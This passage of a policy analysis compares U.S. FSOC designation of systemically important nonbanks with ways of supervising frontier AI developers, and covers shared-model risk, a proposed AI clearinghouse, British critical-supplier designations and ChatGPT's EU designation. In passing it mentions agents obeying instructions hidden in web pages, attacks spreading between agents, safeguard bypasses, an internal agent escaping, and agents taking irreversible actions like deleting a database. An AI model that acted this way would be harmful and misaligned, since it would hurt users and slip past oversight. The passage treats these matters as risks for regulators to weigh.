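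The record partly supports the charge that FSOC acted arbitrarily. Collyer found that FSOC had not followed its own standards. It released Prudential when the company was larger than it had been when designated. It also examined the biggest asset managers, which run investment funds for others, but after heavy industry lobbying it switched in 2014 to studying their activities instead. This does not prove that the four companies were safe. Collyer did not decide whether MetLife was dangerous, only that FSOC had not properly shown that it was.

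Designating a few firms also affects competition. Sullivan & Cromwell notes the concern that a designated company would bear costs its competitors did not. If MetLife had to hold more capital than an undesignated insurer half its size, some of its customers would probably have moved to that insurer, much as borrowers in London moved from regulated banks to foreign branches. That could be a benefit if several medium-sized insurers are less dangerous than one giant, but a problem if the competitors ran the same risks and failed together. This second possibility is part of the wider debate over whether to regulate firms or activities.

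Critics also say the Federal Reserve would force bank rules on businesses that are not banks. Banks owe depositors money on demand, so they need a cushion against sudden withdrawals. A life insurer may not have to pay a claim for thirty years, so it buys long-term bonds to match. A rule that discouraged such bonds could make the insurer less safe. Hill remains skeptical that rules designed for large banks would work for many nonbank businesses.

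Designated insurers at first faced a serious risk of bank-style capital rules, because the Dodd-Frank Act appeared to require bank capital minimums for every designated company. Congress fixed that in December 2014 by letting the Federal Reserve treat insurance differently. The Federal Reserve proposed separate capital rules for designated insurers in 2016 but never completed them. AIG, Prudential and MetLife therefore avoided the damage that critics feared from bank-style capital rules, but much of the protection that designation was supposed to provide never took effect either. The companies did face closer supervision and years of uncertainty.

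The last main objection is that designation leads investors to believe the government considers a company too important to fail. If they expect a rescue, they will lend to it more cheaply and watch it less carefully. This objection has the least support. A company that expected a valuable guarantee would have little reason to fight designation in court for three years, as MetLife did. MetLife's shares rose by about 5% on the day it won, so investors evidently thought designation would cost the company more than an implied rescue was worth. FSOC's 2026 proposal even lists the loss of an implicit "too big to fail" subsidy among the possible benefits of designation.

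### Regulation by threat

Supporters think the power to designate firms has much of its effect without being used. Law professors Daniel Schwarcz and David Zaring made this argument in their 2017 article *Regulation by Threat*. Congress could not list every risky thing a nonbank might do, and companies would have found ways around a list. Instead, it gave FSOC broad discretion, so a company hoping to avoid Federal Reserve supervision has to avoid becoming dangerous in any way FSOC might notice. On this view, the vague criteria that critics complain about are an advantage because companies cannot design their businesses to fall just outside them.

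Schwarcz and Zaring were among the academics who filed briefs in the MetLife appeal, according to MetLife's *Brief for Appellee* (2016).

Kress made a related argument to the Senate Banking Committee in March 2019, when FSOC had just proposed its activities-first guidance. He argued that designation had made the financial system safer by changing the companies FSOC designated and by discouraging others from taking similar risks, and that the new guidance would give up those benefits.

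GE Capital supports the first half of that argument better than the others. Prudential kept growing, and AIG closed most of its swaps business well before designation, while the government owned a majority of the company. MetLife announced in January 2016 that it would separate much of its American retail business, and named regulation as one reason. But it went ahead in 2017, after it had won in court, so it must have had other reasons.

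The second half is much harder to test, because a company that decides against a risky expansion seldom announces it. Researchers could look for companies that kept their assets just under $50 billion or their debt just under $20 billion after FSOC published those figures. An unusual cluster just below either figure would show that companies wanted to avoid review, but not that they had become much safer, since a company with $49 billion in assets is about as dangerous as one with $51 billion. It would also count against the claim that vague criteria are what deter companies, because the companies would be responding to the one precise part of the process.

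The threat of designation can also influence regulators. In August 2012 the head of the SEC could not get enough votes for new rules on money market funds, which had suffered a run in 2008. Timothy Geithner, then Treasury secretary, urged FSOC to act and raised the possibility of designating funds or their activities. In November FSOC proposed a formal recommendation to the SEC, which has no legal force but is embarrassing to ignore. The threat left the SEC with a choice between writing the rules itself and having the Federal Reserve write them. The SEC adopted reforms in 2014, but a change in its leadership also helped, so the threat may not have been the only cause.

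The threat of designation seems the most promising use of this power for AI. A body that could designate a frontier developer might rarely need to do so if the threat persuaded a slow sector regulator to deal with a known danger, or persuaded a developer to open its records. The body would first need some authority over the developer, as FSOC has over nonbanks. British coordinating bodies lack such authority.

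A threat also has to be believable. Suppose designation would cost a large fund company $200 million a year. If its executives think there is a 10% chance of designation, eliminating that chance is worth up to $20 million a year. If they think the chance is 1%, eliminating it is worth only up to $2 million, and most changes that make the company safer would cost more.

The chance of designation has probably been low for years. FSOC has designated no company in over a decade, according to American Banker, even after November 2023, when the rules made designation easier and the administration supported the power in principle. In May 2024 FSOC warned that nonbank mortgage companies could fail together in a downturn, but it asked Congress and state regulators to respond and designated none of the companies.

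FSOC warned that mortgage companies posed a danger but did not designate any of them. This makes it less plausible that designations are absent because deterrence is working and no company is dangerous enough. The evidence that the threat of designation deters companies comes mostly from 2012 to 2016, when FSOC was designating companies and others had reason to think they might be next.

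## Whether the risk lies in the firm or in the activity

FSOC's guidance has alternated between starting with companies and starting with activities, mostly because administrations changed. Research on financial regulation offers a better basis for choosing between them, which is how the damage would occur.

### The test developed in finance

In *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (2022), Borio, Claessens and Tarashev of the Bank for International Settlements classify financial rules by what they limit, regardless of what triggers them. They call a rule activity-based if it limits one activity on its own. A cap on mortgages at 90% of a home's value is activity-based because the lender only has to look at the loan and the home. They call a rule entity-based if it limits a combination of activities within one firm. Bank capital requirements do this by comparing how a bank funds itself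 with everything it has lent or invested.

An activity-based rule is better when an activity can break down even though the firms performing it are healthy, and when a regulator can make the activity safer without considering the rest of the firm. Regulators need an entity-based rule when a firm's failure would cause the activity to break down. Borio and colleagues count any disruption that threatens the financial system as a failure, even if the firm is not bankrupt.

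Many of the worst problems in finance come from combinations. A fund is fairly safe if it owns twenty-year loans and its investors cannot withdraw for twenty years, or if its investors can withdraw tomorrow and it holds only cash. But a fund that owns twenty-year loans and lets investors withdraw tomorrow can collapse within days. A regulator who examined only its loans, or only its withdrawal terms, might find nothing wrong.

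Borio and colleagues therefore object to the slogan "same activity, same risk, same regulation", since two lenders can make identical loans and pose very different risks. They also dispute the common belief that activity-based rules treat all competitors equally, because such rules can take account of size. If one company handles most of a country's payments, a regulator concerned with the whole system should hold it to stricter operating standards than a small competitor.

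### Why finance needs both kinds of rule

Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz (2019), in *Regulating Entities and Activities*, use the 2008 crisis to argue that neither rules for firms nor rules for activities are enough alone. AIG nearly failed because trouble in its derivatives business combined with trouble in its securities lending. The investment banks Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns borrowed short-term in several ways to hold mortgage securities that were hard to sell. A rule against one form of borrowing might have led them to use more of another.

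Supervising only the largest firms would have missed many of the mortgage lenders that contributed to the crisis. They were too small to threaten the system individually, but they had nearly identical business models. Firms can also share weak cybersecurity, or a risk model that leaves out the chance of a national fall in house prices. If the Federal Reserve corrected such a flaw only at the firms it had designated, the others would still have it.

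Kress and colleagues also argue that regulators can identify dangerous firms more easily than dangerous activities. They are probably right about new activities whose risks nobody has seen yet. But FSOC's experience with MetLife suggests that it is easier to identify a large firm than to convince a court that its failure would do serious damage.

Activity-based rules are hard to apply in practice because someone must have authority over everyone who performs the activity. FSOC can only recommend such rules to other agencies. Kress and colleagues count nine federal financial regulators, plus the Treasury, with direct authority over cybersecurity at financial firms, which state regulators also share. They conclude that activity-based rules against systemic risk need a single regulator for the whole financial system. A rule for every agent that reads medical letters, moves money or drafts legal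 documents would cross many more regulatory boundaries.

### Technology companies in finance

Large technology companies that offer payment services or loans are a closer comparison for AI developers than insurers are. In *Regulating big techs in finance*, Carstens, Claessens and colleagues explain that these companies can expand quickly because they already have data from online shopping and social media.

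*Big tech regulation* (Ehrentraud, Evans and colleagues, 2022) describes how a big tech company escapes full supervision. It usually offers payments through a licensed subsidiary. The license covers the subsidiary, but the subsidiary may depend on data and computers it shares with the rest of the group. Banks may also rent computing power from the group, so a technical failure could stop the group's payment service and its competitors' systems at the same time. Yet the payments regulator may have no right to demand information from the parent company.

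Ehrentraud and colleagues doubt that capital and liquidity requirements would help much, because most of the risks come from the company's conduct and from who depends on whom, not from weak finances. They compare two other remedies. "Segregation" would separate the group's financial business from the rest and restrict the data and technology the two share. "Inclusion" would supervise the whole group and set requirements for governance, conduct and operational resilience, adding financial requirements only where appropriate.

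Segregation would achieve little at a frontier developer. The developer could sell a health agent and a payment agent through separate subsidiaries, but if both agents used the same model, both might misread the same numbers. Separating them properly would require each subsidiary to train its own model, which would defeat the purpose of a general-purpose one. Inclusion fits better because it covers what the subsidiaries share.

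### Two kinds of systemic risk from a developer

A frontier developer could run out of money, which would hurt its lenders, suppliers and customers. Or its model could have a fault or come under attack, and cause harm in many sectors at once while the developer remained profitable. People call both dangers "systemic", but they need different remedies.

A fault shared by many users of ordinary software has already caused widespread disruption. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about 80 minutes, but people had to repair many of the computers by hand. The company survived, and holding more capital would not have prevented the outage.

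A developer's financial collapse calls for entity-based rules under Borio and colleagues' test, because the danger lies in the combination of the developer's debts, its long-term spending commitments and its customers' dependence on it.

The test at first seems to favor an activity-based rule for a shared fault, because the model can fail its users even when its supplier is financially healthy. Such a rule works if a regulator can examine the model on its own. For example, the regulator could require any model sold for reading medical letters to pass a test on copying numbers correctly, whoever built it.

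Testing the model is not enough when the danger comes from how the developer's activities interact. Suppose a developer uses one model to write the software for its payment agent, check that software for errors and monitor payments for suspicious activity. A regulator who looked at each practice separately might approve all of them. But if the model consistently misses a certain kind of error, it may introduce that error into the software, miss it during the check and fail to flag the payments that result. Only someone who can examine the whole company would notice that its safeguards all depend on the same model. This shared dependence, along with the risks that arise in training, is the best argument for supervising developers as firms.

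Supervising only the largest developers would not be enough if many companies' models had the same fault. If training on similar data had taught most models to obey instructions hidden in web pages, smaller developers' agents would need the same protection. Regulators would then need a common rule for models or agents, much as they needed rules on mortgages because small lenders shared the same flaws.

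### FSOC's criteria applied to a developer

FSOC built its six original criteria around financial distress, so they suit a developer's bankruptcy much better than a fault in its model.

| Criterion | If the developer runs out of money | If its model has a fault or comes under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Carries over: assets and debts | Needs a new measure: how many people and businesses use the model, and what its agents do for them |
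| Interconnection | Carries over: losses to lenders, suppliers and investors | Needs a new measure: which essential services depend on the model, directly or through other software |
| Lack of substitutes | Carries over: whether competitors could take on its customers | Carries over, if the regulator also checks whether competitors' models have the same weakness |
| Leverage | Carries over: borrowing compared with the owners' money | Fails |
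| Liquidity mismatch | Carries over: long computing contracts paid for by customers who can leave sooner | Fails |
| Existing scrutiny | Carries over: who supervises its finances | Carries over: who can examine its models, security and internal use |

Interconnection would be the hardest to measure. A hospital might buy scheduling software from a company whose subcontractor sends patients' messages to a frontier model. The model's developer knows the subcontractor but may not know about the hospital, and the hospital may not know which model it depends on. A regulator could find these links by requiring essential services to trace the models behind their software, much as it might ask banks to list their important suppliers.

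When FSOC looked at substitutes, it considered how fast competitors could expand, what it would cost customers to switch and how soon a disruption would cause harm. These questions also apply well to AI. A software company might connect its product to another model in an afternoon but need weeks to check that the new model reads discharge letters correctly. If thousands of customers switched at once, competitors might lack the computing power to serve them. FSOC was more concerned when a company's competitors faced the same risks, and this concern is just as important for models with similar weaknesses.

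Leverage does not measure shared faults, because a misread number harms a patient equally whether the developer has borrowed heavily or not at all. Calling an agent with broad permissions and little supervision "leveraged" would only be a metaphor. It would be clearer to measure the permissions themselves, such as how much money agents can move without human approval.

### What is proved about shared models

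*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) describes mathematically what happens when many agents depend on one model. Nagaraj and Lee, who wrote it, both work in the Federal Reserve System, but the paper is preliminary and does not represent the Federal Reserve's views.

Suppose a million people use agents, and a model has a 1% chance each year of developing a fault that costs each of its users $100. If everyone used a different, independently built model, about 10,000 people would lose $100 in a typical year, an average of $1 per user. If everyone used the same model, nobody would lose anything in 99 years out of 100, and everyone would lose $100 in the remaining year. The long-run average would still be $1. But in the worst 5% of years, the average loss would be $20 per user with the shared model and barely more than $1 with independent ones.

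Nagaraj and Lee prove that adding more agents does not remove this extra risk. Let *p* be the yearly chance of a shared fault, *M* the loss it causes each user, and *w* the fraction of all years that the regulator considers, starting from the worst, where *w* is at least *p*. As the number of agents grows, the average loss in those years approaches *Mp*/*w* plus the average loss from unrelated mistakes. In the example, *Mp*/*w* is $100 × 0.01 / 0.05 = $20.

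Under this formula, a shared model would do no more harm than independent models in the worst 5% of years only if it were twenty times less likely to develop the fault. A leading developer's model might well be more reliable than one a hospital could build, and so do less harm in an average year, but a twentyfold advantage is a lot to expect.

They also model an attack that spreads from one agent to another. The outcome depends on the average number of connections per agent, multiplied by the chance that the attack passes along each one. If the result is below 1, the attack reaches only a few agents. With four connections and a 50% chance, the result is 2, and an attack that takes hold reaches about 80% of the agents. Dividing the agents into ten isolated groups would limit the attack to about 8% of all agents, unless the attacker could start in several groups at once. These figures assume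 a very large network with random connections, whereas real agents may cluster around a few popular services.

Using several different models helps, but Nagaraj and Lee show that it may not be enough. Agents that follow each other's behavior more closely during a crisis can all make the same mistake, even when their models have nothing in common. For example, trading agents might copy each other's sales in a falling market.

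A popular model may also attract more attacks. If the attacker's reward grows with the number of agents and the cost of an attack does not, each new customer makes the model a better target. Nagaraj and Lee also find that companies left to themselves spend too little on prevention because some of the benefit goes to others. This supports requiring precautions by law, at least when one company's breach can spread to others.

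Their most pessimistic result is that monitoring cannot reduce the shared risk from irreversible actions. This result depends heavily on assuming that a reviewer cannot intercept such an action in time. Software that reliably stopped an agent before it deleted a database would make that assumption false.

Nagaraj and Lee prove all of these results from stated assumptions and do not measure them. Their simulations reproduce the formulas, but with illustrative numbers that are not calibrated to any real deployment. Their work is good evidence that adding users does not dilute a shared fault, but a regulator cannot use it to estimate how likely such a fault is in a current model or to decide how many customers are too many.

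### A proposal for watching the whole industry

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts macroprudential bank rules, which protect the financial system as a whole, to the AI that developers use internally. Developers would report dangerous abilities and security breaches to a government clearinghouse, at first voluntarily. The clearinghouse would look for patterns that no single developer could see. For example, if the same method of bypassing safeguards worked on two developers' systems in one reporting period, the clearinghouse would treat this as a warning about the whole industry.

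Mehta would also place some developers in a stricter class, called "Systemically Important AI Institutions". Developers would qualify based on their models' abilities, their concentration of computing power or the number of other systems that depend on them. The process resembles FSOC designation, but its criteria are better suited to shared faults.

Under Mehta's proposal, the safeguards required of each model would depend partly on a score that multiplies its training compute by its autonomy and its reach, the last two on a scale from 0 to 1. If two models have the same training compute and autonomy, but one has a reach of 0.5 and the other 0.01, the first scores fifty times higher. Weighting by reach makes sense for products on the market but works less well for the internal systems that the proposal also covers, because an internal agent affects few outsiders until it escapes or the developer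 releases it. Mehta deals with this by setting a minimum reach for highly capable models. For many internal models, the score would then depend on where officials set that minimum.

The proposal contains no experiments, and Mehta says that the measurements needed to track connections between developers do not exist yet. Developers could also try to lower their scores without becoming safer, as banks have done with their own estimates of risk. To address this, Mehta would have developers publish a standardized score alongside their own and let outside auditors check both. The plan is reasonable for a trial, but the scores have not yet been shown to measure danger reliably.

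### Where the comparison with banks fails

Bank depositors have a reason to panic because the last to withdraw may get nothing. An AI developer's customers mostly don't, because if half of them leave, the model will usually work just as well for the rest the next day. Fear alone is therefore much less likely to bring down a developer's service than a bank, although lenders could still refuse to renew the developer's loans.

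A developer can also correct a model hosted on its own servers for every customer at once, much faster than a bank can rebuild its capital. This advantage of shared dependence is a reason against splitting demand among many small suppliers that might fix the same fault at different speeds.

Correcting an AI model does not fix downloaded or stolen copies, reverse a payment or restore a deleted file. When a bank fails, its supervisor can close it and transfer the deposits to another bank. But closing an AI developer would leave the downloaded copies running and might end security updates for everything else.

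Mehta adds that AI has no equivalent of a balance sheet for an auditor to check, and no market whose prices continuously reflect how risky a developer's models are. AI also changes within weeks or months, while credit booms develop over years. A supervisor modeled on bank regulators would have less information than they do and less time to use it.

### Where activity might go

If strict rules covered only a few frontier developers, customers could switch to downloadable models, which they can run without the original developer's monitoring. The Bank of England's governor expects such models to gain abilities like those of Mythos. Cost would slow the switch, because large models need expensive chips and skilled staff. A financial regulator would still oversee a bank that switched, but there might be no regulator overseeing someone who runs a personal agent at home.

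Foreign developers are another alternative, and Mehta warns that uneven rules could create havens for them. Users can also get around national restrictions. When Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks, and demand jumped for VPNs, which can hide a user's location. The episode shows that people will go to some trouble to keep a service they value, but not how many would leave one that safety rules only made slower or more expensive.

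Smaller firms could attract customers by staying just below a threshold for size or spending. They do not need to repeat all of a leading developer's research if they can build on a published model, as DeepSeek did with one of Meta's. Mehta would adjust thresholds as the technology advances, so that companies have less reason to plan around a fixed number. However, frequent changes make it harder for a growing company to know when the rules will apply.

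If most duties began at release, a developer could also avoid them by keeping a powerful model for its own use. Mehta notes that companies often use their most capable versions internally first, and that tools never intended for sale remain largely outside formal regulation. But holding back a model does not prove that a developer is avoiding regulation, as Anthropic's restriction of Mythos showed.

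No single kind of rule covers all these routes. Firm-level rules may miss small and foreign companies, and rules on models often miss internal use. A government mainly worried about internal use therefore has the strongest reason to choose firm-level rules.

### Whether designation promises a rescue

One objection to designating a firm as systemically important is that it implies the government would rescue the firm, which makes its loans cheaper. This objection was weak for insurers, since MetLife sued to escape designation. It may be stronger for AI developers, which need far more new money and so would gain more from cheaper loans.

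People are already discussing a rescue, although FSOC has no power to designate an AI developer. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming 'too big to fail'*, reports that Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, raised that question in August. Schmid was concerned about the scale of investment. According to Stanciuc, large technology companies have committed nearly $2.4 trillion to AI spending, and chipmakers, cloud providers and model developers have invested in one another. Those connections can lead people to expect a rescue even without an official list of important companies.

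In November, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) called on Congress to make clear that "No AI company is too big to fail" and that taxpayers would not fund a bailout. This promise would help only if investors believed it. Kress and colleagues doubt that governments can keep such promises in a crisis, when letting a company fail may look worse than breaking the promise.

American law already has rules to prevent rescues. Since 2010, emergency lending programs for nonbanks have had to be open to at least five firms, and the Federal Reserve may not use one to save a particular company from insolvency. Kress and colleagues point out that officials could still design a broad program that included the company they wanted to save. They could also let a financial firm become a bank holding company, as Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley did in 2008. An AI developer would find that much harder, because the law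 restricts the nonfinancial business of bank holding companies.

A refusal to rescue a developer is more believable if the developer can fail without its services suddenly stopping. Regulators could require each designated developer to set aside enough money to run its models for six months, name a company that would take over the servers, and help hospitals and other essential customers prepare to switch. Shareholders and lenders would still lose their money. Such a plan could make a bailout less likely, although nobody would know how well it worked until a large developer failed.

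The rescue objection has little force against designation for model safety. Money can keep an insolvent company running, but it cannot correct a faulty model or undo its agents' actions. A legislature could give a supervisor authority over a developer's testing, security and internal use without offering the company emergency loans, and state in the law that designation carries no promise of public support.

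## Designated technology firms in Britain and the European Union

In the summer of 2026, Britain and the EU brought several large technology companies under direct supervision. The British Treasury named four cloud companies as critical to finance, and the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. An amendment to the AI Act also made the EU's AI Office the only supervisor of most AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model. None of these steps made a single authority responsible for everything a general-purpose agent does.

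### Critical suppliers to British finance

British banks and insurers rent much of their computing power from cloud companies. Financial regulators could once influence these companies only through the firms that bought from them. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury usually acts on a recommendation from the regulators. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA then oversee the supplier jointly.

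The regulators' rules for these suppliers took effect on January 1, 2025, but they apply only to designated companies, and no company was designated for the first 18 months. During that time, in October 2025, a cloud outage affected numerous financial firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026).

In January, the Treasury Committee, a committee of MPs, recommended in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, and accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach to AI. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, rejected that description in an April letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). The Treasury replied that it was still gathering evidence for possible designations, according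 to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026).

Breeden made a fair point about the Bank's wider work, which includes simulations of AI trading agents. But the committee's impatience about designation was reasonable, because by January the power to designate firms was about two and a half years old and the rules were complete.

The Treasury announced its first four designations on July 10, and they took effect three days later. The UK Government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* lists them as Microsoft Ireland Operations, Google Cloud EMEA, Amazon Web Services EMEA and Oracle Corporation UK. The Next Web's *The UK just declared Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle 'critical'* reports that the Treasury had found that two-thirds of British firms rely on these four clouds.

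The four companies must act with integrity, care and prudence, manage their risks, and deal openly with the regulators. More specific rules cover cybersecurity, their own suppliers, and changes to their systems. The rules on system changes address the kind of mistake that caused the CrowdStrike outage. According to Tech Monitor, the companies must also test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents.

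Regulators can publicly censure a company that breaks the rules, attach conditions to its services, or forbid it to supply financial firms. A ban would be very hard to use, because suddenly barring Amazon from serving British banks would cause the disruption that the law is meant to prevent. Censure and conditions are more believable threats.

### The limits of the British designations

The regulators oversee only the important services that these companies provide to finance. Suppose a bank and a hospital run their agents in the same Amazon data center. The regulators can ask how Amazon would restore the bank's service after a fire, but they have no authority over the hospital's service. The hospital may still benefit, since any fire protection Amazon adds for the bank would probably protect the whole building.

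Oversight also covers only the resilience of those services, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Designation is not authorization to do financial business. Resilience mainly concerns whether a service keeps running and how quickly it recovers. An agent that never stops running but misreads one number in fifty might not cause any incident that the supplier has to report.

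No company that mainly develops AI models is on the list. Google and Microsoft build models, but the Treasury designated their cloud subsidiaries. These subsidiaries also sell access to other developers' models, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's. A bank that rents a model this way may get some indirect protection, because the cloud company has to manage risks from its suppliers. If the bank buys directly from the developer, no company on the list is responsible for the model.

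The Treasury could designate an AI developer without a new law, because the power covers any type of supplier. The Treasury Committee welcomed the first four designations but said the government might need to add specific AI firms as financial companies use more AI, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). From March 2027, financial firms must keep registers of their important suppliers, which the FCA expects will help it identify candidates for designation.

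### The longer European list

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act began to apply in January 2025, the month Britain's rules took effect. Three EU financial regulators used the act that November to designate 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft (Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025)). The EU took ten months to make its first designations, compared with eighteen in Britain.

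National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered 'critical' tech providers to financial sector* also names Bloomberg, IBM, the London Stock Exchange Group, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services. None of these eight companies mainly develops AI models.

The EU law covers only suppliers of information and communications technology, while the British law could cover any service whose failure would threaten the financial system. Even so, the EU has designated more companies. A longer list is more likely to include a less obvious dependency, such as a data feed that most traders use, but it spreads the supervisors' attention over more companies. British and EU regulators have agreed to share information, which should help because at least three corporate groups are on both lists.

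### Is ChatGPT a search engine?

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online services that carry or store other people's information. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the European Commission designates them. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine", making it the first AI chatbot to come under these rules in its own right. The only other services in the category were Google Search and Microsoft's Bing.

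OpenAI had reported 159.1 million monthly EU users, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). Una Hajdari reports in Euronews's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that this figure covers only ChatGPT's search function and is an average over the six months to March 2026. It was 32% higher than the average for the previous six months. The Commission publishes such figures without endorsing how companies calculate them, but OpenAI's was more than three times the threshold, so a modest error would not have changed the designation.

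The harder question was whether a chatbot is a search engine. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* had noted that ChatGPT is not strictly a search service. The Act defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format".

*Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that ChatGPT clearly meets this definition when it searches the web. A written answer is a format like any other. Some websites block ChatGPT, but Google's coverage is also incomplete, since it indexes only about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages. The AI Act's preamble also describes a chatbot that searches the web as a possible search engine.

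Another objection is that ChatGPT is not an intermediary. Lorente and Gardhouse cite Hacker and colleagues, who point out that the model writes the text rather than the user. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that users supply the prompts and the instructions for customized versions of ChatGPT, and that OpenAI stores both on the users' behalf. This may be enough to meet the legal definition, but it is an awkward basis for regulation, since most of the concern is about ChatGPT's answers and not the prompts and instructions OpenAI stores.

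They also argue that ChatGPT is a search engine when it answers from its training alone, because the knowledge in the model serves the same purpose as an index. This is much less convincing, because the definition requires a search of websites, and a model that learned from websites during training does not search them when it answers. By the same reasoning, a model downloaded to a laptop with no internet connection would be a search engine.

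The European Commission avoided most of this debate. Its *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can respond to questions "including by searching the web". Lorente and Gardhouse had wanted the Commission to treat ChatGPT as partly a platform too, since users can publish customized versions of it, but the Commission designated it only as a search engine. As of February 2026, no court had applied the definition of a search engine to generative AI, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), so a judge may still have to decide whether the Commission was right.

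### OpenAI's new duties

OpenAI must assess the systemic risks of its service every year and take steps to reduce them. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, users' health, fundamental rights, elections and public security. OpenAI must also pay for independent audits, keep a public record of the advertisements it shows, and give approved researchers access to data. The Commission supervises these duties with Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, and can impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

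Press reports differ on when the duties begin. Hajdari and MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026) give the end of November, while PPC Land gives the end of December. The European Commission says that OpenAI has four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027", so on its timetable the deadline had not passed in early December.

Penalties may take much longer. The Commission designated the shopping platform Temu in May 2024 and opened proceedings five months later. It fined the company €200 million in May 2026 for failing to assess the risks of illegal products. The law sets no deadline for finishing a case. A fault in an agent could appear and disappear several times in two years, so these powers are better suited to changing how OpenAI manages risk than to stopping an urgent harm.

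### Are ChatGPT's agent actions covered?

The Commission has not said publicly whether the designation covers what ChatGPT does as an agent. It can investigate the functions behind the search engine and "where applicable, any related system". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, see a case for treating the chat function as a related system, which would require OpenAI to assess its risks. They consider the question unsettled, and it is even less certain that a function that makes payments would count.

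Suppose the kidney patient lived in France and used ChatGPT for her errands. If it searched the web for advice on metformin and showed her a dangerous page, the designation would fairly clearly cover that. If it searched for a better insurance policy and then canceled her old one, the designation would cover the search but might not cover the cancellation. If it misread her letter and sold her fund without searching, the Commission would have to argue that the agent was a related system and that its mistakes posed one of the listed risks.

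It might succeed if the mistakes were common enough. The Act's list of risks from large search engines includes harm to consumer protection, which it counts as a fundamental right, and to users' well-being. OpenAI must also assess these risks before it adds a function likely to have a critical effect on them, and a new payment agent might qualify. But these duties concern patterns across a large service, and they would not require a refund for the patient or a check before each sale.

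OpenAI also sells its models to other companies, and the designation does not cover the products those companies build. A hospital's discharge software may use the same model as ChatGPT, but it is not a search engine and has far fewer than 45 million users.

### The AI Office as sole supervisor

The third change was a general rule that named no company. The original *EU AI Act* gave the AI Office non-exclusive authority to supervise an AI system if the same company had developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. The amendment known as the Digital Omnibus made that authority exclusive from August 2, 2026, and extended it to cases where two companies in the same group built the model and the system. A developer therefore cannot change its supervisor by moving its agent business into a subsidiary.

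The European Union's published final text also gives the AI Office exclusive authority over AI systems that are all or part of a very large platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act. ChatGPT qualifies on both grounds. Anthropic's Claude products qualify on the first, although neither the British Treasury nor the Commission has designated Anthropic in the decisions described here.

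The Office's exclusive authority generally covers the company that provides the system, not its customers. If a recruitment agency in Lyon uses ChatGPT to rank applicants, the AI Office supervises OpenAI and a French authority supervises the agency. If the agency instead uses an agent that a local startup built on OpenAI's model, the French authority supervises both the agency and the startup, and the AI Office supervises only the model, even though the two agents could make identical mistakes for the same reason.

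The AI Office has strong powers over the companies it supervises. It can:

- demand information, explanations and access to an AI system;
- enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff;
- make a company's promises legally binding;
- order a company to correct a breach, or take its system off the market;
- impose fines, and daily penalties to enforce its decisions.

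If a national authority suspects a breach by a company that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the Office to act, and the Office must say within four months whether it will.

### The exceptions for finance, products and public services

The amendment leaves four groups of systems with national authorities, even if one company built both the system and the model:

- systems related to products under the EU's product safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery;
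- high-risk systems used to run critical infrastructure, such as electricity or water supply;
- certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions;
- high-risk systems used in the administration of justice.

*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the legislators wanted national authorities to keep responsibility where specific sectoral supervision already exists. The EU has therefore combined a central supervisor for developers with sector regulators for some of the most sensitive uses. The same amendment moved most AI rules for machinery from the AI Act's direct scope into machinery law.

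The finance exception covers only systems that financial institutions provide and that fall under Article 74(6) of the AI Act. That article makes financial supervisors responsible for high-risk systems directly connected with an institution's financial services. If a bank trained its own model and built a lending agent on it, the bank's usual supervisor would probably enforce the AI Act. If OpenAI sold the bank a lending agent, the AI Office would still supervise OpenAI, and national authorities would supervise the bank's use of the agent.

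Under the product exception, different authorities could supervise a developer's health features and the rest of its business, again depending on the purpose the developer declares. National authorities would supervise a medical device that Anthropic built on its own model, while the AI Office would supervise a general-purpose Claude agent that someone used to manage their medication.

ChatGPT's position is less clear. In the final text, the four exceptions apply only to the first ground, that one company or group built both the model and the system. The second ground, being part of a designated platform or search engine, has no exceptions. Under a literal reading, ChatGPT's designation could therefore bring a medical feature inside it back under the AI Office. Legislators probably did not mean to override medical regulators this way, and the outcome would also depend on whether the feature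 was really part of the search engine.

### A strong supervisor with few rules to enforce

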